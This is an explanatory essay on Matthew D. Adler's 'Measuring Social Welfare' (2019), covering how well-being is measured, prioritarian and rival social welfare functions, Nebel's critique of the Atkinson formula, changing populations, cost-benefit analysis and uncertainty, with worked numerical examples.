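# Matthew D. Adler's "Measuring Social Welfare: An Introduction" (2019)

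## What is the book for, and how does its method work?

*Measuring Social Welfare* (2019), by Matthew D. Adler, introduces the social welfare function (SWF), a tool from welfare economics for judging government policies by their effects on people's well-being. Economists have long used SWFs in the theory of taxation and in climate economics, but governments mostly have not. Adler, who teaches law, economics and philosophy at Duke University, holds that the tool suits any policy choice, from pollution limits to health care.

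Adler wrote the book for students and for fellow law professors who might be interested in economics or philosophy without working in either, as he told Abrahamson and Jitendranath (2023) in the interview *What Public Policy Can Be*. The tool is itself mathematical, so he could not remove all the mathematics, but he moved the heavier part to an appendix.

Two earlier books led up to this one. In *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006), Adler and the law professor Eric Posner were unpersuaded by the usual defence of cost-benefit analysis (CBA), a method that values a policy by adding up what its effects are worth in money to each person. That defence holds that a policy is good if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Adler and Posner instead defended CBA as a rough proxy for overall well-being. Adler then questioned why anyone should settle for a rough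 proxy, and in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012) he wrote a 635-page defence of prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone worse off. The 2019 book covers much of the same ground for a wider readership and gives more room to rival views, though Adler still clearly favours prioritarianism.

After a short introduction, the first chapter surveys the whole framework, the second covers how to measure well-being, and the third and fourth describe the competing SWFs and the arguments for and against them. The fifth applies the framework to the regulation of fatal risks. The last two discuss the framework's role in government and open research questions.

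### From a policy to a ranking

The SWF framework has three components, which an analyst applies in order. The first is a well-being measure, w, which gives each person a number for how good their whole life is in a given outcome. An outcome is a simplified model of how the world might turn out, since nobody can think through a complete possible world, and it records a few attributes of each person, such as income, health and length of life. Applying w to everyone in outcome x produces a list with one number for each of the N people, (w₁(x), …, w_N(x)). The second component is the SWF itself, a rule that ranks these lists. The third is an uncertainty module, which ranks policies when the analyst knows only how probable each outcome is.

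Suppose that a county can afford either to keep a clinic open or to build a commuter road. The choice affects two people: Ann, who is healthy, and Ben, who is seriously ill. With the clinic, Ann's lifetime well-being is 20 and Ben's is 10; with the road, Ann's is 25 and Ben's is 9. (The numbers come from the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a family choosing between city and suburb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) recounts the example.) This completes the first step, which represents the clinic as the list (20, 10) and the road as the list (25, 9).

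A utilitarian SWF ranks policies by adding up everyone's well-being, so the road wins by 34 to 30. A prioritarian SWF first puts each number through a transformation g that gives gains to worse-off people more weight, and then adds. If g(w) is −1/w, the clinic wins narrowly, by −0.150 to −0.151. If g is the square root, which favours the worse off more mildly, the road still wins, by 8.00 to 7.63. An analyst who gives Ben priority must therefore also specify how much. Adler regards this as an ethical choice that data about the clinic and the road cannot settle.

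In practice, nobody knows exactly what the clinic would do for Ben. It might cure him or do nothing. Each policy could therefore lead to any of several lists, each with its own probability, and the uncertainty module uses these lists and probabilities to rank the policies.

### What the numbers measure

All this takes the 20 and the 10 as given, but someone has to produce them. Philosophers have three main theories of what makes a life go well. On a hedonic account, such as Jeremy Bentham's, only pleasure and pain count. On an objective-good account, certain things make a life better whether or not the person wants them. The legal philosopher John Finnis, for example, lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. On a preference account, a life is better for a person if that person would prefer it.

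*Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq, 2021) formalizes the difference between preference and objective accounts of well-being. It describes a life as a "history", a pair (a, R), where a is a bundle of attributes and R is the person's preferences. On a preference account, well-being w(a, R) is at least as high as w(a*, R) exactly when R ranks a at least as high as a*. On the simplest objective account, well-being depends only on a, so two people with the same bundle are equally well off whatever their preferences. The SWF framework can use any of these theories. Economists mostly work with preferences, and Adler mostly does too.

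Adler counts only preferences that are well informed, rational and about the person's own life. In his example of bad information, Felix has watched many courtroom dramas and wants to be a litigator, but doesn't know that litigators spend most of their time reading documents and writing briefs, which would bore him. The requirement that preferences be about the person's own life deals with a case from Parfit, in which a traveller meets a sick stranger on a train, hopes the stranger will recover, and then forgets the meeting. If the stranger recovers years later, the traveller's wish has come true, but it is hard to believe that this makes the traveller's life any better.

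Economists call this filtering "laundering", and the worry is that too much of it leaves preferences that are no longer the person's own. The economist Tyler Cowen would prefer red wine to Coca-Cola if he had perfect information, but he doubts that this has much to do with his welfare in a world where he lacks the information. Adler borrows his answer from the philosopher Peter Railton, who has the informed self rank lives in which the actual self may be quite uninformed. Someone who knew everything about wine could still judge that a life with beer is better for a drinker who has no interest in wine. This resolves the puzzle in theory, but in practice analysts must still decide what counts as good information, and Adler's only safeguard is that they sincerely try to find out what people would want.

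Adler's reason for deferring to preferences has changed since the book. By 2023 he thought that any theory of well-being is ultimately a theory of objective goods, and that we let autonomous adults decide how to balance those goods in their own lives because we respect their autonomy. On that view, a sufficiently depraved person loses the right to deference, and the evaluator instead judges what is good for them, as with a child.

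### One scale for people who want different things

If everyone had the same preferences, measurement would be fairly easy. The standard device is the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which economists derive from a person's choices between lotteries. If those choices satisfy a few conditions of rationality, there is a function u that assigns each attribute bundle a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. Multiplying u by any positive constant and adding any other constant gives a function that fits the same choices equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are different scales for the same temperatures.

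This does no harm when we consider one person, but it prevents us from comparing two, as a small example from Adler and Decancq shows. One person's utility function assigns three possible bundles the values 1, 3 and 5, and another's assigns them 1, 5 and 4. If we multiply the first person's numbers by 50, then with the first bundle the first person has 50 and the second has 1. If we instead add 10 to the second person's numbers, the first has 1 and the second has 11. The two changes give opposite answers about who is better off, though neither alters anyone's preferences.

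The economist John Harsanyi proposed a solution in the 1950s. He suggested that, as well as ordinary preferences, people have "extended preferences" over whole lives, including the beliefs and tastes of whoever leads them. In an example from Voorhoeve's (2013) review of Adler's 2012 book, Zelda compares being Arthur, an Epicurean philosopher with Epicurean tastes, with being Bob, a Lutheran preacher with Lutheran tastes. On Harsanyi's view, she could do this by imagining herself in each man's place, and all rational people would arrive at the same ranking. A utility function for that ranking would then measure everyone's well-being on one scale.

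Adler kept the idea and rebuilt it, first in *Harsanyi 2.0* (2011) and again in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014). He objects that Zelda cannot judge out of self-interest what it would be like to be Arthur, because she would cease to exist if she took on his body, memories and desires. She must compare the two lives from outside. He also objects that Epicureans and Lutherans disagree about what a good life is, so there is no common ranking. In 2012 Adler proposed counting one life as better than another only where all informed and rational extended preferences agree. Voorhoeve replied that they may agree on so little that the project of ranking policies would be at risk.

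The philosophers Greaves and Lederman found in *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016) that combining different people's extended preferences faces a problem similar to Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. In a companion paper, *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2018), they granted that extended preferences make sense as a concept but judged them an unpromising basis for comparing people's well-being.

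The 2019 book uses a simpler method. The evaluator picks a "low" and a "high" bundle of attributes such that everyone with the low bundle is equally well off, whatever their preferences, and so is everyone with the high bundle. Each person's utility function is then scaled to equal 0 at the low bundle and 1 at the high one. The well-being of a person with attributes a and preferences R is w(a, R) = s·u(a) + t, where u is a utility function for R, s = 1/(u(high) − u(low)), which is positive, and t = −s·u(low). Suppose Ann and Ben each have seventy years of life with the same good income and the same constant joint pain. Ann is indifferent between having this bundle for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of the high bundle and a 40% chance of the low one, so her well-being is 0.6. Ben minds pain less and is indifferent when the chance of the high bundle is 80%, so his well-being is 0.8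 and he is better off than Ann.

Voorhoeve had recommended something very similar in his review. Health economists assign 0 to death at a young age and 1 to ninety years in good health, and use each person's choices between lotteries to set the values in between. He liked that this combines fixed points shared by everyone with personal values in between. But preferences cannot determine the fixed points, so the evaluator has to judge that, for example, an ascetic and a bon vivant who both have the high bundle are equally well off.

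The use of lotteries in the measurement is also disputed. If two people rank all lives identically when outcomes are certain but differ in their appetite for risk, Adler's method still gives them different numbers. The economist Marc Fleurbaey objects that a completed life contains no uncertainty, so attitudes to risk shouldn't count in judging how good it was. Adler answers that people constantly have to choose under uncertainty, and that a theory of well-being is incomplete if it doesn't cover prudent choice.

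Adler also reviews the main alternative, equivalent income, which needs no lotteries. If someone with asthma and an income of $40,000 would be just as content with $30,000 and perfect health, this measure puts their well-being at $30,000. It is not yet clear how much the choice between the two measures matters. Adler and Decancq cite a study of about 20,000 Germans in which the two resembled each other more than either resembled income or reported life satisfaction. But they also cite a study of Russia between 1995 and 2005 in which the two differed substantially.

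### Comparability and the dictatorship result

Adler's second chapter explains why the framework cannot avoid this trouble by giving up comparisons between people, as many economists have wished to do. If such comparisons mean nothing, then Ben's scale is arbitrary relative to Ann's, and an analyst can stretch or shift it without losing any real information. A sensible rule should keep the same ranking when that happens, but adding up the numbers can change it. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten makes the clinic (20, 100) and the road (25, 90), so the clinic, which lost before, now wins by 120 to 115.

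Adler cites a theorem that a rule unaffected by every such rescaling must be a dictatorship if it also satisfies Strong Pareto, the principle that an outcome is better when someone gains and nobody loses. The case of two people shows why. Take any two outcomes, one better for Ann and the other better for Ben. By stretching and shifting each person's scale separately, one can turn the numbers for that pair into the numbers for any other such pair. A rule unaffected by rescaling must therefore settle all their conflicts the same way: always for Ann, always for Ben, or always as a tie.

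Conflicts between Ann's and Ben's interests can't all be ranked as ties. If they were, (2, 1) and (3, 1) would each tie with (1, 2), and so with each other, although Ann is better off in (3, 1) and Ben is no worse off. The remaining option is a dictator, one person who wins every conflict, however small their gain and however large the other's loss. The other person's interests count only when the dictator is indifferent. Few would call this an ethical ranking. It violates anonymity, the principle that it makes no difference which person has which level of well-being, which Adler considers fundamental to ethical reasoning.

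From this, Adler concludes that we should not adopt a view of well-being that allows comparisons only within a single life. Abrahamson and Jitendranath put to him the objection that this reasoning is backwards. On their objection, we should first find the correct theory of well-being and only then see whether an SWF can use it, because a theory can be inconvenient for policy analysis and still be true.

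In his defence, Adler argues that moral reasoning has no fixed starting point. He uses the method of reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Views about well-being and views about ethical evaluation may each change in light of the other. He also offers a case that does not depend on the theorem. Amy has a high income, good health, many friends and an absorbing intellectual life; Bob is poor, ill, friendless, bored and miserable. Amy is better off than Bob, and in Adler's view only economists would doubt it.

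The example supports interpersonal comparisons more than the method does. Adler admits that someone who starts as a sceptic about comparisons and then learns of the dictatorship result can restore equilibrium by dropping either the scepticism or the SWF, since the theorem shows only that they cannot keep both. The reason to drop the scepticism is that comparisons like the one between Amy and Bob seem so plainly right. Adler and Decancq also support such comparisons with the principle that two people with the same attributes and the same preferences are equally well off. This principle justifies some comparisons but not all, and Adler accepts that some lives probably cannot be ranked against each other. The book assumes a complete scale because a single measure is so much easier to work with.

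### Only outcomes, and only well-being

The framework rests on two large assumptions. The first is consequentialism, the view that the ranking of policies depends only on the outcomes they may produce. The framework therefore gives no independent weight to a prohibition on killing one person to save five. Adler finds consequentialism persuasive but is not certain of it, and he does not try to convert its opponents. He told Abrahamson and Jitendranath that a book on that dispute would change few minds, whereas there was useful work to do in developing the consequentialist side.

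The second assumption is welfarism, the view that only people's well-being numbers matter in ranking outcomes. If each person is as well off in one outcome as in another, the two outcomes are equally good. The economists Amartya Sen and John Roemer have objected that this ignores how the numbers came about. Ben may have a well-being number of 10 because he was born with his illness or because he gambled away a fortune, and welfarism treats the two cases the same. Sen has explored rankings of outcomes that also count respect for rights. Adler does not adopt this approach because he sees no reason to care about rights apart from their effect on people's welfare.

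Adler thinks that strict welfarism falls short on responsibility. In the last chapter, which also extends the framework to policies that affect who will exist, he observes that two people at the same level of well-being may have unequal claims to an improvement if only one of them is responsible for being there. He therefore draws on the economic literature on equality of opportunity, particularly Roemer's work. The SWF would then rank lists of well-being adjusted for responsibility, so that bad luck nobody could have avoided would count for more than the result of a gamble freely taken. In 2023, Adler described how to build that adjustment into a prioritarian rule as still an open question.

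## Which rule should rank distributions of well-being?

Adler compares five kinds of rule for ranking lists of people's well-being numbers. The utilitarian rule adds the numbers. The prioritarian rule first applies a transformation g, which always rises with well-being but more and more slowly, and then adds the results. Leximin compares the worst-off person in each list, moves to the next worst off if those two tie, and continues upwards. A rank-weighted SWF multiplies the lowest number by the largest weight, the next lowest by a smaller weight, and so on, before adding. A sufficientist SWF sets a threshold for having enough. It treats people below the threshold as a prioritarian would and people above it as a utilitarian would, and it always gives priority to those below when the two groups' interests conflict.

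Adler sorts these rules by five axioms. All the rules satisfy strong Pareto (an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses) and anonymity (it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being), so they differ only on the other three. Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if none is lost and the gap between them shrinks. Separability requires that people who are equally well off in two outcomes not affect how those outcomes are ranked. Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than another, it remains better after a small enough change in people's well-being.

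| Rule | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | yes | yes | fails | yes | yes |
| Prioritarian | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes | yes | fails |
| Rank-weighted | yes | yes | yes | fails | yes |
| Sufficientist | yes | yes | fails | yes | fails |

Only the prioritarian row has no failures. Adding more rivals would not change that because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, any welfarist ranking that satisfies the last three axioms must be prioritarian. The case for prioritarianism therefore depends on how good those axioms are, and each has opponents.

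### Should equal gains count equally?

Suppose Arthur's well-being is at level 9 and Bob's is at level 2, and a policy would move them to 8 and 3. The total stays at 11, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Adler's argument for the policy, which Voorhoeve sets out with these numbers, compares the two men's claims. Each has a claim to the outcome in which he is better off. Each has one unit at stake, so neither claim is stronger in that respect. If a person's level of well-being affects the strength of his claim at all, Bob's is stronger because he is worse off.

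A utilitarian can deny that a person's level of well-being affects the strength of their claim, and hold that only the size of the gain matters. In their encyclopedia entry, Adler and the philosopher Nils Holtug state this view as a rival axiom, Difference Comparison. When two people's interests conflict and the choice affects nobody else, the outcome with the larger gain is better, and equal gains make the outcomes equally good. Any welfarist ranking that satisfies this axiom must be utilitarian. Adler's argument from claims assumes at its crucial step that level may matter, so it has little force against someone who finds Difference Comparison obvious.

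Utilitarians can also explain why Pigou-Dalton looks so attractive. A thousand dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so utilitarians already favour redistributing a good deal of money. But the 9 and the 2 measure well-being, so they already include that effect. A utilitarian may suspect that anyone who still leans towards Bob is counting it twice. *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich 2015) quotes the economist Partha Dasgupta, who called the extra weight for the worse off "ad hoc".

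The philosopher John Broome doubts that there is a separate view here at all. If we take the transformed numbers g(w) and call those "well-being", the prioritarian sum becomes a utilitarian one. Adler and Holtug reply that a well-being measure must be plausible in its own right, and that nobody may rig it to fit a moral ranking. This seems right, but it works only if we have some independent way to say how large a gain in well-being is. Adler's measure gets this from choices between lotteries, so the dispute over whether lotteries belong in the measure bears on this one too. (Adler grants that utilitarianism also has an advantage under risk.)

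### Bystanders and absolute priorities

Rank-weighted rules fail separability because a person's weight depends on who else is above or below them. The encyclopedia entry gives an example with three people, weighted 3, 2 and 1 from worst off to best off. A policy would move Able from 50 to 54 and Baker from 100 to 90, without affecting Rick, who lives far away. If Rick is at 70, the weighted total is 392 with the policy and 390 without it, so the rule favors the policy. If Rick is at 10, the totals are 228 and 230, so the rule rejects it. Parfit made a similar complaint about average utilitarianism, which implies that whether it is wise to have a child today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

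The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks bystanders should sometimes matter. He imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose people would benefit. He thinks the travellers should sacrifice more to do this if those people are the worst off in the universe than if they are the best off, even though the people's well-being and gain are the same in both cases. Prioritarians can answer that the cases differ because, when others are worse off, we regret that the asteroid cannot go to them instead.

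Few people have strong feelings about continuity as such, so the debate is about the rules that violate it. Under leximin, if a pill can either keep one person's tension headaches from getting slightly worse or cure thousands of slightly better-off people of a serious chronic illness, preventing the worse headaches takes priority. Sufficientism has the same problem at its threshold. The philosopher Roger Crisp defends a threshold on the ground that compassion stops above some level of well-being, since we feel none for the rich when we compare them with the super-rich. Holtug replies that if half of a population lives for 300 years and half for 100, and 100 years is already enough to reach the threshold, it still seems better for everyone to live for 200. These cases are stronger evidence against absolute priority than for continuity itself, because a rule can violate continuity in milder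 ways, such as by using a second prioritarian formula only to break ties in the first.

### The Atkinson formula

Prioritarianism is a family of rules, one for each g. Adler prefers the branch named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, in which

g(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln w when γ = 1.

The priority parameter γ can be any positive number. The rule approaches utilitarianism as γ falls towards 0 and leximin as γ grows without limit.

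The rules rank the two-person distributions (1, 9) and (4, 4) differently. The utilitarian SWF ranks (1, 9) higher, by 10 to 8. With γ = 1/2, g(w) is 2√w, so the distributions tie, with (1, 9) scoring 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 and (4, 4) scoring 2 × (2 + 2) = 8. With γ = 1, (4, 4) scores higher, by about 2.77 to 2.20, and it ranks higher for every γ above 1/2. Leximin also ranks (4, 4) higher, because its worst-off person is at 4 rather than 1.

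γ also sets the exchange rate between gains to people at different levels of well-being. The slope of g at level w is w^(−γ), which is the moral weight of a small gain to someone at that level. A small gain at level 1 therefore counts 4^γ times as much as the same gain at level 4. That is twice as much for γ = 1/2, four times for γ = 1 and sixteen times for γ = 2.

Adler and Norheim (2022), in the introduction to *Prioritarianism in Practice*, leave the degree of priority to the evaluator's judgement of what is reasonable. The exchange rate can inform that judgement. An evaluator can consider what share of a small transfer of well-being from someone at level 4 must reach someone at level 1 for the transfer to be acceptable. An evaluator who requires at least a quarter has a γ of 1, and one who requires at least half has a γ of 1/2. The chosen γ also has implications for other cases, which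 may lead the evaluator to reconsider it. For example, a γ of 2 makes a small gain at level 1 count a hundred times as much as the same gain at level 10.

Asking the public instead may not yield a value of γ, because no positive γ fits someone who consistently rejects Pigou-Dalton. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, reviewed questionnaire studies and laboratory experiments with real payments, and found that a large fraction of subjects do not accept the principle at all. Subjects also cared a great deal about where income differences came from, so some may have been reacting to who deserved what, which Adler's basic framework leaves out. Adler discusses separately, in his chapter on government, how much weight officials should give to citizens' ethical views.

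### Why Atkinson?

Adler prefers the Atkinson family because its rankings, unlike those of any other prioritarian rule, stay the same when everyone's well-being is multiplied by a positive constant k. This multiplies every Atkinson score by k^(1−γ), or adds the same amount to every score when γ = 1, so the order doesn't change.

The Kolm-Pollak SWF is a prioritarian rule that ranks distributions by the sum of g(w) = −e^(−λw), with λ > 0. When λ = 0.1, it ranks (1, 9) above (4, 4), with totals of −1.31 and −1.34. If all the well-being numbers are multiplied by ten, it ranks (40, 40) above (10, 90), with totals of −0.04 and −0.37. Adler and Treich find such a reversal indefensible. Two measures that differ only by a constant factor represent the same levels, differences and ratios of well-being. A rule that ranks outcomes differently under the two treats them as if they differed on some further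 fact about well-being, and it is hard to see what that fact could be.

But the Atkinson ranking can change when the same amount is added to everyone's well-being. Adding 5 to everyone in the tied example gives (6, 14) and (9, 9). With γ = 1/2, the unequal distribution now ranks higher, with a score of 12.4 against 12. An Atkinson SWF therefore needs a ratio scale, with a meaningful zero, whereas a utilitarian SWF does not when the outcomes compared have the same population. Adler's well-being measure assigns 0 to a low bundle, but only to put people with different preferences on a common scale, so this does not settle where the meaningful zero should be.

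The choice of zero has large consequences because the weight w^(−γ) grows without limit as someone's level approaches zero, whatever the value of γ. Adler and Treich therefore describe zero as a point of absolute priority. In his 2012 book, Adler put the zero at a neutral life, one exactly as good for the person as never existing. In the 2019 book, he does not commit to a particular zero.

### Nebel's objection

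Adler concedes in a footnote that the Atkinson family's inability to handle negative well-being is "a significant downside". In *Utils and Shmutils*, a review essay on the book, the philosopher Jacob Nebel (2021) argues that this is reason enough to reject the family.

Some lives may contain so much suffering that they are worse than a neutral life. If zero marks the neutral life, these lives have negative numbers. With γ = 1/2, the formula then includes the square root of a negative number, so the sum is undefined and the rule cannot rank anything, however many other people are doing well. Other values of γ give terrible rankings. With γ = 3, g(w) is −1/(2w²), which rises as a negative w falls, so making miserable people more miserable counts as an improvement. With γ = 2/3, g(w) is three times the cube root of w, so taking well-being from the most miserable to give to the less miserable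 counts as an improvement.

Adler could restrict the rule to cases in which every life is worth living. Nebel answers that, to apply it, we would have to be certain of this for every person under every available policy, and we never are. We would need another rule for all our actual choices, and it is unclear why we shouldn't use that rule in every case.

Moving the zero down to the worst possible life would avoid negative numbers, but Nebel doubts that there is a worst possible life, since any life could contain more suffering. Adler and Treich also raise the possibility of setting the zero separately for each choice, at the lowest level that anyone has in any available option. Nebel shows that adding an option nobody would choose can then reverse the ranking of two others. In Nebel's example, Ann and Bob (not the Ann of the clinic example) have equally miserable lives, and we can give each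 of them 1 unit or give Bob alone 3. With the zero at their present level, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3). For γ = 1/2 we can compare sums of square roots, and helping both wins by 2 to 1.73. Adding an option that would make each of them 100 units worse off lowers the zero, so the original options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and helping Bob alone wins by 20.15 to 20.10.

No other choice of g would help, because Nebel proves that a prioritarian rule covering both positive and negative levels cannot always keep the same ranking when every level is multiplied by the same positive number. By continuity, some loss −v exactly offsets a gain of 1, so (1, −v, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). If multiplication preserves the ranking, (2, −2v, 0, 0) is also as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). Two Pigou-Dalton transfers, which spread the gain and the loss over four people, turn this into (1, −v, 1, −v),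 which must therefore be better than (0, 0, 0, 0). But (1, −v, 1, −v) repeats the original trade for a second pair of people, so by separability and anonymity it must be exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0), which is a contradiction.

Nebel would rather give up survival under multiplication than prioritarianism, and the second half of the essay explains why Adler's argument for that property fails. Nebel thinks the mistake is to treat well-being levels as bare numbers. A well-being level has a unit, say "utils", just as a mass is 5 kilograms rather than 5. "Multiplying everyone's well-being by ten" can then mean either changing the unit, from utils to smaller "shmutils", while everyone's life stays the same, or making everyone ten times better off. No sensible ranking depends on the choice of unit, but a sensible ranking may well change if everyone becomes ten times better off.

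This rescues the Kolm-Pollak rule. The exponent λw must be a pure number, so λ must have a unit too. In the example above, λ is 0.1 per util. If one util is ten shmutils, λ is 0.01 per shmutil, the exponents stay the same, and (1, 9) still ranks above (4, 4). The ranking reverses only if people really become ten times better off. Nebel compares this to a tree that doubles in height every year. The formula for its growth contains a fixed period of one year, but that doesn't make the year the only correct unit of time.

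Kolm-Pollak rules accept negative numbers and need no fixed zero, so they avoid all the problems that miserable lives raise. Nebel's argument also readmits some rules that are not prioritarian. A sufficientist rule with a threshold of 50 ranks (45, 45) above (60, 30) but ranks (90, 90) and (120, 60) equally, so it fails Adler's test. Sufficientism may be wrong, but it would be odd if a fact about measurement were enough to refute it.

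A Kolm-Pollak rule needs an extra constant, λ, to specify how large an absolute difference in well-being makes a given difference in priority, and we have no independent evidence of its value. Nebel admits that this counts against the rule on grounds of simplicity, but points out that physicists accept a gravitational constant for the sake of a good law. An Atkinson rule also needs a contestable input, the zero level of well-being, so simplicity does not seem to favour Adler's view by much.

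Nebel (2024) later took the idea further in *Ethics without numbers*, which replaces well-being numbers altogether with the properties they represent. Adler and Holtug's 2025 encyclopedia entry does not discuss the objection. It defines prioritarianism by any increasing and concave g, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defer the choice of a particular g for lack of space.

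### When policies change who exists

All of these comparisons assume that the same people exist whatever we do. Many policies break that assumption. Climate policy, for example, may affect how long humanity survives, and so how many people ever live. Parfit came to think that prioritarianism does not apply to such cases.

The simplest way to apply the prioritarian rule to populations of different sizes is to add up g(w) for everyone who exists in an outcome. If g is the square root, 100 people at level 100 score 1,000, while 1,001 people at level 1 score 1,001. The rule therefore ranks the second group higher, even though their lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this sort of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Utilitarians face it too, but only when there are more than 10,000 people at level 1. The prioritarian rule needs about a tenth as much total well-being in the larger group because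 it gives so much weight to well-being at low levels.

The same weighting is an advantage when lives are miserable. Under a prioritarian rule that can handle negative numbers, it takes more mildly bad lives to be worse than ten billion terrible ones than it does under a utilitarian rule. The prioritarian rule can also treat adding a life at −10 as doing more harm than adding a life at 10 does good, which fits the common view that avoiding the creation of miserable children matters more than creating happy ones. An Atkinson SWF with its zero at the neutral life can't produce either result because it can't handle negative numbers.

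One way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to divide the sum by the number of people, but this average version brings back the ancient Egyptians. Another is the critical-level version, which gives each outcome the score

[g(w₁) − g(l)] + … + [g(w_N) − g(l)],

where l is a fixed level above zero. A new life raises the score only if it is above l. With the square root and l = 4, each person at level 100 adds 8 and each person at level 1 subtracts 1, so no crowd at level 1 can ever win. The drawback is that if l is above the neutral life, adding someone whose life is worth living can make the outcome worse.

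Adler endorsed the simple sum in 2009. By 2015, as Nebel notes, he had moved to a critical-level version, in which l is the neutral life and the zero of the well-being scale is somewhere below it. Some bad lives then have positive numbers, so the Atkinson formula can cover them, but only down to zero. The critical-level version still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion for lives just above neutral.

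It also fails Adler's own test. With l = 4, adding a person at level 3 lowers the score by 0.27. Doubling everyone's numbers puts that person at 6, and adding them then raises the score by 0.45. Adler rejected the Kolm-Pollak rule for this kind of reversal. Nebel finds the combination unstable because the argument for the test was about how we measure well-being, which doesn't depend on whether the population is fixed. Adler could reply that l is an amount of well-being, so 4 utils become 8 when the unit halves, and the ranking stays the same. But the same reply works for λ, and it would remove his reason for preferring the Atkinson family.

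## How do its results differ from those of cost-benefit analysis?

CBA calculates a policy's monetary equivalent for each person, which is the change in income they would find as good or as bad as the policy. If Ann would find the commuter road as good as an extra $300, and Ben would find it as bad as losing $200, the amounts add up to $100, so the road passes. The analyst has to know Ann's and Ben's preferences but doesn't have to compare their well-being.

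Economists came to value that feature after Lionel Robbins attacked comparisons between people's well-being in 1932. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to assess policies without such comparisons. This was the compensation test that Adler and Posner rejected as a defence of CBA, and it is now called Kaldor-Hicks efficiency. The road passes the test because Ann could pay Ben $200 and keep $100, but nothing makes her do so, and if she doesn't, Ben is worse off. Tibor Scitovsky also showed in 1941 that the test sometimes ranks each of two allocations above the other. Adler told Abrahamson and Jitendranath that theorists noticed such problems almost at once, but that applied economists and US agencies still treat Kaldor-Hicks efficiency as the standard.

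### Counting dollars

Adler criticizes cost-benefit analysis (CBA) for counting a dollar equally whether it goes to a rich person or a poor one, even though it means less to the rich person. In an Oxford lecture, he called the method "biased toward the rich". He also objects that CBA ignores who gains and who loses, since moving money from one person to another leaves the total unchanged.

Suppose a policy gives $1,000 to someone with an income of $100,000 and takes $500 from someone with an income of $10,000. The net gain is $500, so the policy passes cost-benefit analysis. But if well-being is the natural logarithm of income, the richer person gains ln(101,000/100,000), or about 0.010, and the poorer person loses ln(10,000/9,500), or about 0.051. The loss is about five times the gain, so a utilitarian would reject the policy. Utilitarianism accounts for a dollar's greater effect on a poorer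 person's well-being, but it still doesn't consider how well-being is distributed.

CBA and utilitarianism would coincide if the monetary equivalent were itself the right measure of well-being, as a defender of CBA could say. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, replies that a society where half the people have $10,000 and half have $100,000 would then be no worse than one where everybody has $55,000, which is hard to believe.

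Analysts can correct much of this problem without giving up CBA by multiplying each person's money amount by a distributional weight before adding. Let well-being be ln(income/1,000), which is zero at an income of $1,000. An extra dollar then adds about 1/income to well-being, ten times as much for the person on $10,000 as for the person on $100,000. With weights of 10 and 1, the policy scores 1,000 − 5,000 = −4,000. An Atkinson rule with γ = 1 also weights small gains in well-being in inverse proportion to the person's level of well-being. Those levels are 2.3 and 4.6, which doubles the poorer person's relative weight to 20 and lowers the score to −9,000.

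Such weights approximate an SWF only when the changes are small, because every dollar a person gains or loses counts the same as the first. If the poorer person lost $9,000, the utilitarian weight would imply a loss of 0.9 units of well-being, but the true loss would be 2.3. Adler also holds that suitable weights can approximate utilitarianism under risk, but that none can approximate the form of prioritarianism he favours.

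### When the outcome is uncertain

Two people face a choice between two options. In the first, a fair coin decides which of them gets a well-being of 9 and which gets 1. In the second, each gets 4 for certain. With γ = 1, the prioritarian score of a distribution is the sum of the logarithms of people's well-being. The probabilities can be used either before taking the logarithms, to find each person's expected well-being, or afterward, to average the scores of the possible distributions.

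Suppose a fair coin flip would give one of two people a well-being of 9 and the other 1, while a certain option would give each of them 4. Ex ante prioritarianism applies the priority weighting, here a logarithm, to each person's expected well-being. Each person expects 5 from the coin flip, so it scores ln 5 + ln 5 = 3.22 and ranks above the certain option, which scores ln 4 + ln 4 = 2.77. Ex post prioritarianism, which Adler prefers, calculates the prioritarian total for each outcome and then takes the expectation. The coin flip's total is ln 9 + ln 1 = 2.20 whichever way it lands, so the certain option ranks higher.

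Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism each violate a principle that looks hard to deny. Ex ante prioritarianism ranks the coin above (4, 4), even though its own standard for ranking outcomes places (4, 4) above either result the coin can produce. This violates Dominance, which requires us to prefer a policy if all its possible outcomes are better than all those of the alternative. Ex post prioritarianism violates the ex ante Pareto principle, on which a policy is better if everyone's expected well-being is higher. No prioritarian method can satisfy both principles. Utilitarianism avoids this conflict because the coin always produces a total of 10, against 8 for the certain option, and gives each person higher expected well-being. Adler grants utilitarianism this advantage under risk, and John Harsanyi built a well-known argument for utilitarianism on the ex ante Pareto principle.

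Adler would rather give up ex ante Pareto. Someone who knew how the coin would land would advise against tossing it, whichever side came up. We already know what that advice would be, so we should follow it. Both people expect to gain from the toss only because nobody knows which of them will end up with 1, though one of them certainly will. Adler concedes that this is probably a minority view among SWF theorists. It is also in tension with his way of measuring well-being, which relies on people's own choices between lotteries, because here both people would choose the coin toss.

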